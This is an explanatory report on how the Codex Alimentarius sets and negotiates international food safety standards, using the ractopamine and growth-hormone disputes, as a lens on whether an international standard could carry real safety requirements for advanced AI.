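# Can an international technical standard carry real safety requirements for advanced AI? Lessons from the Codex Alimentarius

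## What are international standards, and what is the Codex Alimentarius?

The Codex Alimentarius (Latin for "food code") is a collection of international standards, guidelines and codes of practice for food. Governments negotiate its texts in the Codex Alimentarius Commission (Codex), which works under two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO). The agencies' governing bodies set up the Commission in 1961–62, and it first met in 1963 (Food Safety News, *Codex survey shows overall support but areas to improve*, 2025). No government has to follow the texts it adopts, but world trade law has given them legal weight since 1995. Their history therefore shows what can happen when a negotiated technical document has legal consequences even though it is voluntary.

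Companies sell access to advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them) across borders, but the safety rules for it differ by country. An international standard could in principle give governments one shared set of rules, provided that the negotiated text still contained real requirements.

### Standards, regulations and treaties

A technical standard is a published document of specifications or procedures that is voluntary unless a law, contract or treaty gives it force. A regulation is binding from the start because a government issues it under its own legal powers, and the government can penalise people or firms that break it. A treaty binds the states that consent to it and normally applies to firms only when those states pass laws to carry it out.

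The same text can fall into different categories for different businesses. One Codex text describes a method called HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points), in which a food business works out where contamination could enter its production and then monitors those points. Food businesses around the world use it, and many countries have written it into law, according to FoodNavigator's *Codex Alimentarius*. Businesses in those countries are legally required to follow HACCP, while elsewhere it may be a clause in a supply contract or only advice.

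*About Codex texts*, by the Codex Alimentarius Commission (CAC), describes the texts as voluntary, and as enforceable only after a country translates them into national law or regulation. For example, a maximum residue limit (MRL) is the highest concentration of a pesticide or veterinary drug legally allowed in a food, but a Codex MRL is only the concentration "recommended by the CAC to be legally permitted". Codex texts get their legal weight chiefly from two agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The Commission's *Trade* explains that the SPS Agreement (on food safety and animal and plant health) and the TBT Agreement (on technical regulations and standards for goods) both encourage governments to align national rules with international standards, and that the SPS Agreement names Codex as the benchmark for food safety.

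It also matters whether a standard is a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a minimum of protection that everyone must meet, while a ceiling is a level beyond which a government must justify stricter protection. The same number can serve as either. Suppose that an international standard sets a residue limit of 10 micrograms per kilogram. If the limit is a floor, a country may not allow 20. If it is only a ceiling, that country may allow 20, but a neighbour that wants to allow only 5 must justify its stricter limit. In food, according to FoodNavigator, other countries may ask WTO members that want stricter rules than those of Codex for a scientific justification.

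### What consensus means

International standards bodies aim to adopt texts by consensus, which is best understood as adoption without sustained formal opposition. Not every member has to agree. How much disagreement a body allows depends on its rules and on who applies them.

The two main international standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which also write standards for AI. Their members are national standards bodies, one per country, which are often private associations rather than government agencies. Their joint procedures define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", reached through a process that tries to reconcile conflicting arguments (ISO/IEC, 2026). The leaders of the committee drafting a standard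 decide whether an objection counts as sustained opposition. If it does not, they record it and continue. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but the committee can proceed even if they fail, because the procedures state that sustained opposition is not a veto. The objector can appeal.

After the committee stage, ISO and IEC put the draft to a 12-week ballot of all national bodies instead of judging whether there is consensus. The draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. The count excludes abstentions and negative votes submitted without technical comments. If the committee then makes technical changes, it can put the final draft to a second ballot, which lasts six weeks and has the same thresholds. Just over a quarter of the voters can therefore block a standard,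 but only if they give technical reasons.

Codex has no definition of consensus. Its secretariat asked committee chairs how they recognised it, then reviewed the matter in the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Concept of "Consensus" and its Application within Codex* (2008). The chairs' answers included "a generalized sense of 'nodding' in the room" and the absence of sustained objections on substance. The replies also included a warning that, without a definition, members may take consensus to be whatever the chair rules before moving to the next agenda item.

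This vagueness seems deliberate, since members have declined chances to end it. A 2002 evaluation of FAO and WHO food standards work proposed that consensus should mean that no more than one member present formally objected. Governments' comments were mixed, and in 2003 the Commission kept its existing approach. India then pressed for a definition over several years. Opponents replied that a definition would be hard to agree on and might damage a spirit of compromise that already worked.

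A government that dislikes a text but will not block it can enter a reservation in the meeting's report. Leprêtre (2025) describes a mild case in which the European Union, Norway and Switzerland entered reservations about a standard for fresh dates because it allowed 1% decay in the top grade, "Extra" class. They argued that a grade meaning exceptionally high quality should tolerate no decay.

### The fallback to voting

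When consensus fails, Codex can vote. Under the Codex Alimentarius Commission's rules of procedure, each member has one vote and a simple majority of the votes cast is enough. The European Union may vote in place of its member states, with as many votes as it has member states present. The quorum for adopting a standard is a majority of the members attending, and that majority must be at least a fifth of all members. With 189 members today, a fifth is 38, so in theory 20 votes could adopt a worldwide standard.

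No recorded vote has been that extreme, but some have been close. In 1997 the Commission adopted a revised standard for natural mineral waters by 33 votes to 31, with 10 abstentions. The standard would have failed under the ISO and IEC thresholds, because it received 52% of the votes cast and needed 67%. That vote, and an equally contentious one on growth hormones in 1995, left many members unhappy with the procedure. In 1999 members added a rule that the Commission may vote on a standard only after efforts to reach consensus have failed. They also discussed requiring a two-thirds majority but could not agree on it. The 2002 evaluation later recommended the same change.

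Codex still uses simple majority votes. In 2023 the Commission voted first to advance and then to adopt residue limits for zilpaterol, a drug that makes cattle put on more lean meat, over what Leprêtre (2024) calls the "firm and definitive opposition" of the European Union and several other members, including China. Majority voting prevents a minority from blocking a standard, but this does not always make standards stricter. In the zilpaterol vote, the outvoted members were the ones who opposed permitting residues.

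### How Codex is organised

The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Who we are* lists 188 member countries plus the European Union. More than 240 accredited observer organisations, 171 of them non-governmental, can submit papers and join the discussion but cannot vote. The Commission normally meets once a year, an Executive Committee manages the programme of work between sessions, and a secretariat at FAO in Rome handles the administration.

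Committees do most of the drafting. Some cover a commodity, such as fats and oils, and others cover a general subject, such as labelling or pesticide residues. Unusually, member states host them. The host country organises the committee, pays its operating costs and appoints its chair, while delegations pay for their own travel. In the 2025–26 calendar of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the committee on food additives met in China, the one on food labelling in Canada and the one on veterinary drug residues in the United States.

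This keeps the central budget small, but it lets a chair appointed by the host judge whether delegations have reached consensus, a term Codex has never defined. The main safeguard is informal. A delegation that disagrees with the chair's judgment should say so, and according to the chairs themselves, the chair should then reconsider and allow further discussion.

A proposal for a new standard begins with a project document that states its purpose, its need for scientific advice and a timetable, which should not normally exceed five years. In its Procedural Manual (2023 edition), the Codex Alimentarius Commission then prescribes eight steps:

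1. The Commission decides to develop the standard and chooses a committee to do the work.
2. The secretariat arranges a first draft. For residue limits, it circulates the figures that independent FAO/WHO expert committees have recommended.
3. Members and interested international organisations comment on the draft, including on what it would do to their economic interests.
4. The committee considers the comments and may amend the text.
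5. The Executive Committee reviews the text, and the Commission decides whether to adopt it as a draft standard.
6. Members and interested organisations comment a second time.
7. The committee considers those comments and may amend the text again.
8. After another review by the Executive Committee, the Commission decides whether to adopt the text as a Codex standard.

The Commission can skip steps 6 and 7 by a two-thirds vote if the committee recommends it. It can also send a draft back to any earlier step, or hold it at step 8 without adopting it. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Procedural Manual 31st Edition* (2026) updated some definitions in this part of the rules but kept the eight steps.

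Governments can officially raise economic interests in both rounds of comment, and the Commission must give these comments due consideration at steps 5 and 8. Work can take longer than the five-year norm when members refuse to change their positions. A code of hygienic practice for milk was in development for more than 12 years, stalled because developing countries feared that it ignored the constraints on small dairy farmers. Assurances that the code was voluntary and flexible did not ease their concerns. The solution, a separate text for smallholders, emerged from informal meetings.

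### What the texts contain

Codex has published well over ten thousand standards, guidelines and codes of practice, according to *International Standards for Regulatory Deference Relating to National Food Control Systems* (Wearne, Hinder and Heilandt, 2024), written by current and former Codex officials. The vast majority are numerical maximum levels for additives, contaminants, and residues of veterinary drugs and pesticides in particular foods. Others define the physical and chemical characteristics of nearly 200 traded products, and a smaller group deals with how governments run their food inspection systems.

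A numerical limit is a performance requirement, a rule about what a product must achieve or must not exceed. For example, a maximum residue limit (MRL) for a pesticide in apples lets the grower decide how to stay under the limit. Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) is a process requirement, a rule about how an organisation must work. It requires a business to look for hazards and monitor them, but does not specify how clean the resulting food must be.

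AI standards could take either form. A process requirement could make developers keep a register of the risks they have identified. A performance requirement could specify a set of requests about making a pathogen and cap the share for which a model may give usable help.

The two forms are checked differently. A border inspector can send a crate of apples to a laboratory and learn whether it meets the limit without knowing anything about the farm. To check a process, someone has to look inside the organisation or trust someone else who has.

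### What counts as a real safety requirement

A standard can be long, detailed and widely adopted and still change nothing. A requirement in a standard counts as a real safety requirement only if it meets four conditions:

1. It demands something definite.
2. It would exclude some product or conduct that would otherwise go ahead.
3. Somebody can check compliance.
4. Failure has a cost.

An instruction to "take appropriate measures" against a hazard fails the first condition, unless another part of the text specifies what is appropriate. Failure to meet the second condition is the easiest to miss. A residue limit far above what farmers' actual practice leaves behind would be definite, and a laboratory could check it, but no food would ever fail. Readers can detect this only by knowing what producers would have done without the standard.

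Process requirements can pass the test as well as performance requirements. For example, a rule that a developer may not release a model until an outside evaluator has completed a specified set of tests is a process requirement, and it could meet all four conditions. A requirement to keep a risk register that the developer can fill in however it likes probably meets only the third. A rule can also pass the test without being about safety. A grading rule, for instance, can keep partly decayed dates out of the top class, which lowers the price the seller gets, without protecting anyone's health.

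A standards body has little control over the fourth condition. Codex can write a precise limit and recommend a method for measuring it, but it cannot turn back a shipment or fine anyone. A national regulator can do both once the limit is in national law, and a buyer can refuse delivery under a contract.

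## How do expert committees turn evidence into a food safety limit?

Two expert committees work out the numbers for the Codex limits that governments adopt. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) assesses additives, contaminants and veterinary drugs, and the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR) assesses pesticides. Both carry out risk assessment, the scientific estimate of how likely and how severe a harm is. The governments in Codex then use that estimate to make policy decisions, which is called risk management.

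Keeping the scientific estimate separate from the negotiation over the limit protects the estimate from bargaining. A government's wish to export beef, or to protect its farmers from imported beef, could bias its reading of a toxicity study. If the same delegates estimated the harm and negotiated the limit, outsiders could not tell whether a limit was high because the substance was harmless or because a delegate had negotiated well. Once a separate assessment exists, a government that wants a different number has to find a fault in the science or give some other reason openly.

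### Who the experts are

JECFA is older than Codex. It has met since 1956, according to Food Safety Magazine's *FAO Announces JECFA Roster for 2023-2027* (2023). It began regular work on veterinary drugs in the 1980s, after an FAO/WHO consultation asked for a source of independent advice on residues. JMPR has met every year since 1963, according to FAO/WHO's *Call for experts on Dietary Exposure Assessment of Pesticides Residues in Foods* (2026).

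JECFA has no permanent members. FAO and WHO keep rosters of scientists and invite those whose expertise fits the substances on the agenda. FAO picks the specialists in chemistry and residues, WHO picks the toxicologists, and both invite people who can estimate how much of a substance consumers eat (FAO, 2011). JMPR also has an FAO half and a WHO half, with experts from governments and universities, according to FAO's *Call for submission of applications to establish a roster of experts*.

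Scientists apply to join FAO's JECFA roster, and a panel of at least three people reviews each application. The panel must include an independent expert of international standing, under the selection rules in a call for experts by FAO (2011). The roster for 2023–2027 has 133 scientists from 34 countries. Quality Assurance Magazine reports that they attend in a personal capacity, not as representatives of employers or governments. Before a meeting, they must declare any interests in the substances under review.

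The group that does an assessment can be very small. In 2010, when Codex wanted an urgent review of new data on one drug, five experts did it in an electronic meeting because the secretariat had neither the time nor the money for a regular one.

Neither committee runs experiments. FAO and WHO publish a call for data, and the company that makes the substance usually supplies most of it. Those who submit data may also summarize it for the committee, according to FAO's *Calls for data and experts*. One or more of the experts then draft an assessment, which the committee discusses and publishes.

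### From a toxicity study to an acceptable daily intake

Toxicologists begin by giving groups of animals different doses to find the highest dose that has no effect. One study of ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner, lasted two years and used 60 male and 60 female rats at each main dose. *Ractopamine (addendum)*, Ungemach's toxicology report for JECFA, states that no females given 2 or 60 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day developed benign muscle tumours. At 200 milligrams, 6 of the 60 females developed them, and at 400 milligrams, 27 did.

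The no-effect level for these tumours is therefore 60 milligrams, the highest dose tested at which the researchers saw no effect. It depends partly on which doses they chose. The real threshold could be well above 60 milligrams, since they tested nothing between 60 and 200. It could also be lower, because small studies can miss effects and 60 animals may have been too few to reveal a rare one.

The committee identifies a no-effect level for each kind of harm in each species tested. It normally takes the effect that appears at the lowest dose, provided that effect is relevant to people, and divides its no-effect level by a safety factor. The usual factor for animal studies is 100, which is 10 because people may be more sensitive than the test animals, multiplied by 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. Both tens are conventions, and the committee can change them when it has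 better data or particular concerns.

The result is the acceptable daily intake (ADI), the amount of a substance, per kilogram of body weight, that the committee judges safe to consume every day for life. JECFA writes it as a range starting at zero because only the upper end is a limit.

### From approved use to a residue limit

The maximum residue limit (MRL) for a pesticide starts instead from how farmers use it. Regulators approve a pesticide for certain crops, at a maximum dose, with a maximum number of sprayings and a minimum wait before harvest. Use within those conditions is called good agricultural practice. The company runs field trials at the most intensive use the approval allows, and chemists measure the residues in the harvested crop. JMPR then proposes a limit high enough that residues should not exceed it if the farmer follows the label.

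JMPR uses the ADI only after that. It estimates how much of the pesticide people would eat by combining the median residue from the trials for each food with data on how much of that food people consume. It uses the median because nobody eats food at the legal limit every day for life. If the total is below the ADI, the proposed limit can go to Codex. For pesticides that could do harm in a single meal, the committee also compares the intake from a large one-day portion with a separate short-term value.

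A pesticide MRL is therefore not a toxicity threshold. Suppose a pesticide has an ADI of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 6 milligrams a day for a 60 kg adult, and proper use leaves at most 0.4 milligrams per kilogram in apples. The limit might be 0.5, and an adult could eat 12 kilograms of apples a day at that limit before reaching the ADI. A shipment at 0.6 would break the law and be good evidence that somebody had sprayed too much or too late, but it would not be dangerous.

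For most pesticides, the maximum residue limit (MRL) is based on how much residue approved use leaves in the field, so a very safe pesticide that leaves little residue can have a lower MRL than a more toxic one that leaves a lot. Because the limit follows approved practice, enforcing it will catch growers who break the rules of use but will rarely lead anyone to change those rules. The dietary check can still block a limit, and with it the trade in crops grown under that practice.

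### The ractopamine calculation

Ractopamine is a useful example because JECFA published nearly every step of its evaluation. The drug is a beta-agonist, which means it acts on the same receptors as adrenaline. Farmers add it to feed in the last weeks before slaughter. Its main side effect in people is a faster and harder heartbeat.

When JECFA first assessed ractopamine in the early 1990s, it declined to set an ADI because the data did not establish a dose without effects of this kind. The manufacturer then submitted more studies, including one in people, and JECFA used the human study to set an ADI in 2004.

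The investigators gave six healthy men a placebo and then single doses of 5, 10, 15, 25 and 40 milligrams, with 48 hours between doses, and measured 14 features of heart function. At the three highest doses, the men's heart rates rose by about 20, 30 and 50 beats per minute. The investigators withdrew one man after the 25-milligram dose because of adverse effects on his heart. They saw minor changes at 10 milligrams and apparently none at 5 milligrams.

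The men weighed 75 kg on average, so the ADI follows in three steps:

1. The no-effect level is 5,000 micrograms (µg) ÷ 75 kg, or about 67 µg/kg.
2. The safety factor is 50. JECFA used 10 for differences between people and a further 5 to protect sensitive individuals and to allow for the small number of volunteers. It needed no factor for the step from animals to humans.
3. 67 ÷ 50 = 1.34, which JECFA rounded to 1. The ADI is 0–1 µg/kg, or up to 60 µg a day for a 60 kg adult.

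The monkey studies give a rough cross-check. Their no-effect level was 125 µg/kg, and dividing it by the customary factor of 100 would give 1.25 µg/kg, which also rounds to 1.

As with pesticides, the residue limits describe what approved use leaves behind, in this case in pigs. MacNeil and Soback's *Ractopamine hydrochloride*, the residue report for the same JECFA assessment, explains that farmers usually send treated animals to slaughter within 12 to 24 hours of their last medicated feed. JECFA therefore took residues at 12 hours in pigs on the highest recommended dose, and added three standard deviations to the mean. For kidney, the mean was 27.6 µg/kg and the standard deviation was 22.1. After conversion from the drug's salt form to the drug itself, the result is about 84, and JECFA recommended 90. The same calculation for liver gives about 32, and JECFA recommended 40. Residues in muscle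 and fat were so low that JECFA instead doubled the smallest amount an ordinary laboratory could measure reliably, which gave a limit of 10.

Codex adopted these figures in 2012 by 69 votes to 67 (WHO, *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*, 2012). JECFA tested whether the figures fit within the ADI by assuming that a person eats 500 grams of meat and offal every day, all of it exactly at the limit.

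| Food | Eaten per day | Limit (µg/kg) | Drug at the limit (µg) | Correction | Total residue (µg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle | 300 g | 10 | 3.0 | × 1 | 3.0 |
| Liver | 100 g | 40 | 4.0 | × 5 | 20.0 |
| Kidney | 50 g | 90 | 4.5 | × 6 | 27.0 |
| Fat | 50 g | 10 | 0.5 | × 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 500 g | | 12.0 | | 50.5 |

A laboratory that enforces the limit measures only unchanged ractopamine, but an animal's body turns most of the drug in its liver and kidneys into other compounds. JECFA corrected for this by counting those compounds as if they were as potent as the drug. The correction raises the amount in the basket from 12 µg to 50.5 µg, or from 20% to 84% of the 60 µg ceiling.

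This greatly overstates most people's intake, since few eat liver and kidney every day and residues in most meat are far below the limit. When JECFA repeated the calculation in 2006 with median residues, it estimated 9 µg a day.

But the standard basket contains too little offal to represent people who eat a lot of it. Someone who ate 200 grams of kidney with residues at the limit would take in 108 µg from the kidney alone (0.2 kg × 90 × 6), well over the ceiling. China raised this problem with three studies of its own, which FAO (2010) reviewed. By a rough conversion, kidneys from the Chinese pigs contained a median of 47 to 90 µg/kg at 12 hours, compared with about 14 µg/kg in the manufacturer's studies. Using the highest of the Chinese results, the standard basket gave an intake of about 31 µg a day. In Chinese survey data, the heaviest kidney eaters ate around 200 grams a day. Replacing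 the basket's offal with that much kidney raised the intake to about 61 µg a day, just over the ceiling.

JECFA kept the limits unchanged. It did observe that people who eat a lot of lung, which the basket leaves out, might need a separate limit for it, according to *EU Opposition to Maximum Residue Levels (MRLs) for Ractopamine in Codex* (2012), an advocacy paper from the American Institute in Taiwan, which represents the United States there.

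### The objection to the volunteer study

The European Union had banned beta-agonists as growth promoters in 1996, long before JECFA set its ADI. In 2007 it opposed the draft limits, saying that its own law did not allow the drug. The Codex committee on veterinary drugs moved the limits forward because this was not a scientific argument. The European Commission then asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the EU, whether there was a scientific argument against them.

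In EFSA's *Safety evaluation of ractopamine* (2009), the expert panel agreed with JECFA that ractopamine was unlikely to cause cancer in consumers and that the ADI should be based on human data. But it concluded that this human study could not support an ADI.

The manufacturer had designed the study as a pilot to choose doses for a larger trial, not to find a dose without effects. The panel calculated that a study of six volunteers had less than a 20% chance of detecting a 10% change in the amount of blood the heart pumps. Reaching the usual standard of 80% would have taken about 60 volunteers. The six were also healthy men aged 19 to 26, while a drug that speeds up the heart poses the most risk to people who already have heart disease. When the panel looked at each man's results separately, it could not rule out an effect even at 5 milligrams.

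EFSA also complained that the trial was open-label, meaning that everyone knew who was getting what. Ungemach describes it as single-blind, which normally means that the volunteers did not know, though the investigators probably knew in either case.

JECFA's secretariat replied at a Codex meeting that EFSA had only reviewed JECFA's work, without new data or a risk assessment of its own. It added that the acceptable daily intake (ADI) did not depend on the volunteers alone, because the monkey studies, the most relevant animal studies, supported it. The Codex committee on veterinary drugs agreed in 2009 that no significant new data justified a complete re-evaluation (Food Law News, 2009).

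How much weight the monkey data deserve depends on the reason for excluding the dog data. In a study of eight dogs, the no-effect level for a single dose was only 2 µg/kg. Dividing that by the customary factor of 100 would give an ADI of 0.02 µg/kg, fifty times stricter than JECFA's, and the adopted limits would not come close to meeting it. JECFA judged that monkeys predict the human response better than dogs do. EFSA thought there was too little data to say so, but it conceded that the dogs' true threshold might be much higher than 2 µg/kg, because the next higher dose they received was 50 µg/kg.

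EFSA's statistical criticism seems right, because a study of six people cannot rule out a modest effect at 5 milligrams. It is less clear that this matters for consumers, because JECFA's worst-case basket contains about a hundredth of that dose. JECFA added a safety factor of 5 to account for the doubt. EFSA considered a larger factor but rejected it because it judged that, with so many uncertainties, any figure would be more or less arbitrary. The two bodies had the same data and differed mainly over whether a safety factor can make up for a weak study.

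### Company data and conflicts of interest

FAO acknowledges that most of JECFA's evaluations of veterinary drugs rely on unpublished data owned by the manufacturers. The ractopamine studies came largely from Elanco, then the animal health division of the drug company Eli Lilly. Relying on manufacturers' data gives a company with a product to sell a great deal of influence over which questions get studied, and other scientists cannot easily check the results.

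There are some safeguards. Most of the ractopamine studies followed good laboratory practice, a set of record-keeping rules that lets inspectors trace how a laboratory got its results. The US Food and Drug Administration helped design the volunteer study, and Elanco gave EFSA the original reports on request. It is also hard to see who else would pay for such trials. But good laboratory practice mainly protects against sloppy or invented results. It does not ensure that the company tested the right animals, and it took a government with its own laboratories to show that pigs raised in China could have much more of the drug in their kidneys.

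The best-known conflict-of-interest charge concerns JMPR and the weedkiller glyphosate. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, a WHO body, classed glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. In May 2016 JMPR concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet. The Guardian then reported that the meeting's chair and co-chair both held posts at the International Life Sciences Institute, a research body that had received more than a million dollars in 2012 from Monsanto, which sold glyphosate, and a pesticide industry association. The chair replied that his posts were unpaid.

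Both findings can be true, because the cancer agency assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose, while JMPR assesses whether the amounts in food are likely to. EFSA had also judged a cancer hazard unlikely. The ties therefore do not show that JMPR was wrong, but they did make its conclusion easier to dismiss. That is a serious problem for a committee whose value to governments depends on its independence. Having experts declare their interests in the substances under review only partly solves it, because the dispute was over what should count as an interest.

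### Why EFSA and JMPR reach different answers

The European Commission asks EFSA to comment on JMPR's proposals before the Codex pesticide committee meets. JMPR and the EU disagree often enough that the Commission instructs EFSA to compare any new toxicity value JMPR proposes with the EU's value and explain any difference. EFSA's *Scientific support for preparing an EU position in the 55th Session* (2024) covers the 33 substances that JMPR assessed in 2023, and *Scientific support for preparing an EU position in the 56th Session* (2025) covers the 37 it assessed in 2024. Both attribute differing recommendations to different data requirements, scientific guidelines and policies.

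Two committees that agree on every measurement can still set different limits, often because they define the residue differently. A pesticide or drug breaks down into other compounds, and a committee has to decide which of them to count. When the Chinese laboratories measured ractopamine, they first used a chemical step to turn some of its breakdown products back into ractopamine. In one study they found a median of 216 µg/kg in kidney, while the same kidneys contained about 90 µg/kg by JECFA's definition.

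JMPR and EFSA also use different models of what people eat to estimate residue intake. EFSA's model is based on European diets and includes the EU's own allowance for the chance that one apple in a bag contains much more residue than the average. EFSA then usually compares the result with the EU's toxicity values. A limit can pass JMPR's check and fail EFSA's because Europeans eat more of the crop, because the EU toxicity value is lower, or both.

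EFSA also does not see the original studies for these yearly reviews. It works from JMPR's published report, which leaves out details such as how well the laboratories validated their methods, so EFSA treats its comments as preliminary. When it calls a proposal acceptable, it has found no obvious deficiency in a summary, which is a much weaker check than a second assessment of the same data.

Delays make this worse. JMPR met in September 2024, but its report did not appear until 14 July 2025, so the Codex pesticide committee had to postpone its meeting to September 2025. EFSA had four weeks to draft comments on all 37 substances. An updated version appeared on 6 August with no indication of what had changed, and EFSA kept to the first version because it had no time to compare the two.

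JMPR also has a backlog of periodic reviews, which re-examine older pesticides using newer science. It did only seven in each of the two years. Codex has limits for more than 200 pesticides, so at that pace reviewing them all would take nearly 30 years. In the meantime, some limits still rest on toxicology that a regulator might no longer accept.

### Where the science runs out

Risk assessment and risk management are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. JMPR is changing how it estimates lifetime intake, replacing figures on each country's average food supply with surveys of what people report eating. It is also considering a "high" version of the new method for people whose exposure is well above average. JMPR tested this version for three pesticides against 61 surveys of individual diets. The estimates correlated only moderately with the exposure of the top 2.5% of consumers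 (R² = 0.67). JMPR considered the overall agreement good, but EFSA thought the test insufficient.

Correlation with true intake is a poor test of whether a method for estimating intake is cautious. A method that always estimated half the true intake would correlate perfectly with it but leave consumers underprotected.

At the Codex pesticide committee's 2024 session, members tried to settle whose decision this was. The committee is supposed to define the level of protection, and JMPR is supposed to develop the method. But designing a method requires choosing whether to protect the average consumer or the one in twenty or one in forty with the highest intake. That choice changes which limits pass, and surveys can't settle it. JMPR had already decided to switch to the new method for average intake when the EU and other members asked for more coordination and an assessment of how the switch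 would affect existing limits.

The ractopamine dispute ran into the same difficulty. JECFA had given governments a common method, a public record and a specific number to dispute. EFSA could point to the exact study and dose it doubted, and China could test the residue figures on its own pigs. This allowed a much better argument than if governments had simply asserted that the drug was safe or unsafe. But neither JECFA nor EFSA could tell governments how much risk is acceptable, or whether a small and unproven chance of a faster heartbeat is worth accepting for leaner pork. A government that objects to growth promoters in principle would refuse that trade even if the drug had been tested on thousands of volunteers.

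## What happened when Codex members disagreed over growth hormones?

Governments in Codex have had four long disputes over drugs that make farm animals grow faster or give more milk. The drugs were a group of sex hormones for beef cattle, a dairy hormone called bovine somatotropin, and the beta-agonists ractopamine and zilpaterol. In each dispute, advice from the expert committee JECFA supported a standard, exporting countries wanted one, and the European Union opposed it. Codex rejected residue limits for the beef hormones in 1991 but adopted them in 1995. It adopted limits for ractopamine in 2012 and zilpaterol in 2023, and has not reached a decision on somatotropin.

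### The refusal of 1991

In the late 1970s, reports in Europe linked meat containing sex hormones to early sexual development in children. US agencies found no proof that growth hormones were the cause, according to a 1991 article by Carol Kramer, a US Department of Agriculture official, for the Washington research institute Resources for the Future. European consumers stayed worried, and in December 1985 the European Community decided to phase out all hormones that farmers used for growth rather than treatment. The ban covered imported meat, and the United States considered it protectionism by a region with costly beef surpluses. The US announced tariffs on about $100 million of European goods, roughly the value of the meat trade it expected to lose.

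JECFA had meanwhile judged four of the hormones (estradiol-17β, progesterone, testosterone and zeranol) safe under specified conditions of use. The Commission considered residue limits for them for final adoption in July 1991. According to the session report of the Codex Alimentarius Commission (1991), the Netherlands, speaking for the European Community, objected in principle to limits for a use that the Community had banned, but did not dispute JECFA's evaluation.

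Supporters of the limits replied that Codex had always worked from scientific principles, and that any country could keep banning hormones whatever the Commission decided. Vets also used the same compounds as medicines, so an inspector who found residues in imported meat could not easily tell why the farmer had used them. Supporters also pointed out that negotiators in the Uruguay Round, the trade talks that later created the WTO, had already recognised Codex as a scientific body. Codex might lose that role if it decided on other grounds.

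The limits failed by 12 votes to 27, with 9 abstentions. Only ten of the opponents were Community members, too few to defeat the limits alone. The other seventeen, including China, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, outnumbered the supporters by themselves. Finland, Norway and Sweden accepted JECFA's evaluation and voted for the limits, even though their own laws did not allow hormones as growth promoters.

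Kramer thought the vote had legitimised what Europeans called the "fourth criterion". Regulators usually ask whether a new farm product is safe, effective and of good quality, and the fourth criterion is whether it is needed. Kramer also acknowledged that members might only have wanted to postpone the decision.

### The Statements of Principle and the hormone vote of 1995

When the Commission met in July 1995, the SPS Agreement had been in force for six months, and a Codex limit could now count in a trade dispute. Before they came to the hormones, members argued over the grounds on which Codex should decide anything. The Executive Committee had proposed four Statements of Principle:

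1. Codex bases its texts on sound scientific analysis and evidence.
2. Where appropriate, it also has regard to other legitimate factors relevant to protecting consumers' health and promoting fair practices in the food trade.
3. Food labelling helps with both of these aims.
4. Members that agree on the necessary level of health protection but differ about other considerations may abstain from accepting a standard, without necessarily preventing Codex from adopting it.

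According to the 1995 session report of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, Spain, on behalf of the Community's members, proposed replacing factors relevant for the "health protection of consumers" with factors relevant for consumers. This would have let Codex consider what people want to eat as well as what might harm them. Spain also proposed deleting the fourth statement, which lets a dissenting country opt out of a standard but not block it. The Commission adopted the original wording over the Community's opposition.

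The hormone limits now covered five substances, the four from 1991 and a synthetic steroid called trenbolone acetate. The Community was organising an international conference on the subject for later that year, and European members wanted to wait for it. Their motion to adjourn lost by 28 votes to 31, with 5 abstentions. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, a majority agreed, and the Commission adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions.

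Because the ballot was secret, there is no record of how each country voted on adoption. The roll call on the adjournment gives a rough idea of what had changed since 1991. Of the 31 countries that refused to wait:

- 7 had voted for the limits in 1991
- 8 had abstained
- 6, including China, had voted against
- 10 had not voted at all

Finland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland moved the other way, from supporting limits in 1991 to voting to adjourn. Finland and Sweden had just joined the European Union. The overall reversal therefore owed a lot to which countries attended and to governments that had not taken a side before. The new trade rules probably mattered too, but they pushed in both directions, because exporters had more to gain from a Codex limit than in 1991 and countries with bans had more to lose.

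The European Community's observer complained that a secret ballot contradicted the Codex Commission's decision to become more transparent, and warned that the Community might rethink its participation in Codex. The Netherlands, Sweden, Finland and Spain dissociated themselves from the warning, and the United Kingdom from the entire statement. The vote did not mean that Europe would admit the meat. That October, a British agriculture minister told Parliament that Codex limits were not binding on members and that the Community had banned hormonal growth promoters since 1988, according to Hansard (1995). The ban later led to a WTO case.

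### Somatotropin, the standard that never got a vote

Bovine somatotropin raises the milk yield of dairy cows. Its limits reached step 8, the final step, at the same 1995 session, and the European Union again moved to adjourn. This time the motion passed by 33 votes to 31, with 6 abstentions, even though the United Kingdom voted against it. Hungary, Iran, Lebanon and South Korea had opposed a delay on the beef hormones but supported this one.

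Third World Network reported that at a later session in Rome, the Commission put the matter aside until there was enough consensus, because a vote would have been too close. By 2012 the opponents were citing animal health, animal welfare and the drug's possible contribution to antibiotic resistance. According to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), the United States replied that these issues lay outside Codex's mandate and that no food safety question remained.

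Antibiotic resistance doesn't fit that argument well, because it harms people and is hard to call a matter of taste. The concern is that cows given the hormone may need more antibiotics. That risk doesn't depend on how much hormone is left in their milk, so a residue limit cannot address it.

The Commission asked JECFA for an updated review, its third of the drug, but members still disagreed. In July 2015, after what DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015) calls a "mammoth debate", the Commission again left the limits at step 8. No later session appears to have adopted them. The postponement, which had passed by two votes, held up the standard for at least twenty years.

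### Ractopamine: deadlock, then a margin of two votes

The ractopamine limits had been stuck at step 8 since 2008, according to Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork*. In 2010 the Commission's chair set up an informal group of eleven members (including Brazil, China, the European Union and the United States) and two observers to look for a compromise. The group met several times but found none. The European Union complained afterwards that the process had not always been transparent or neutral.

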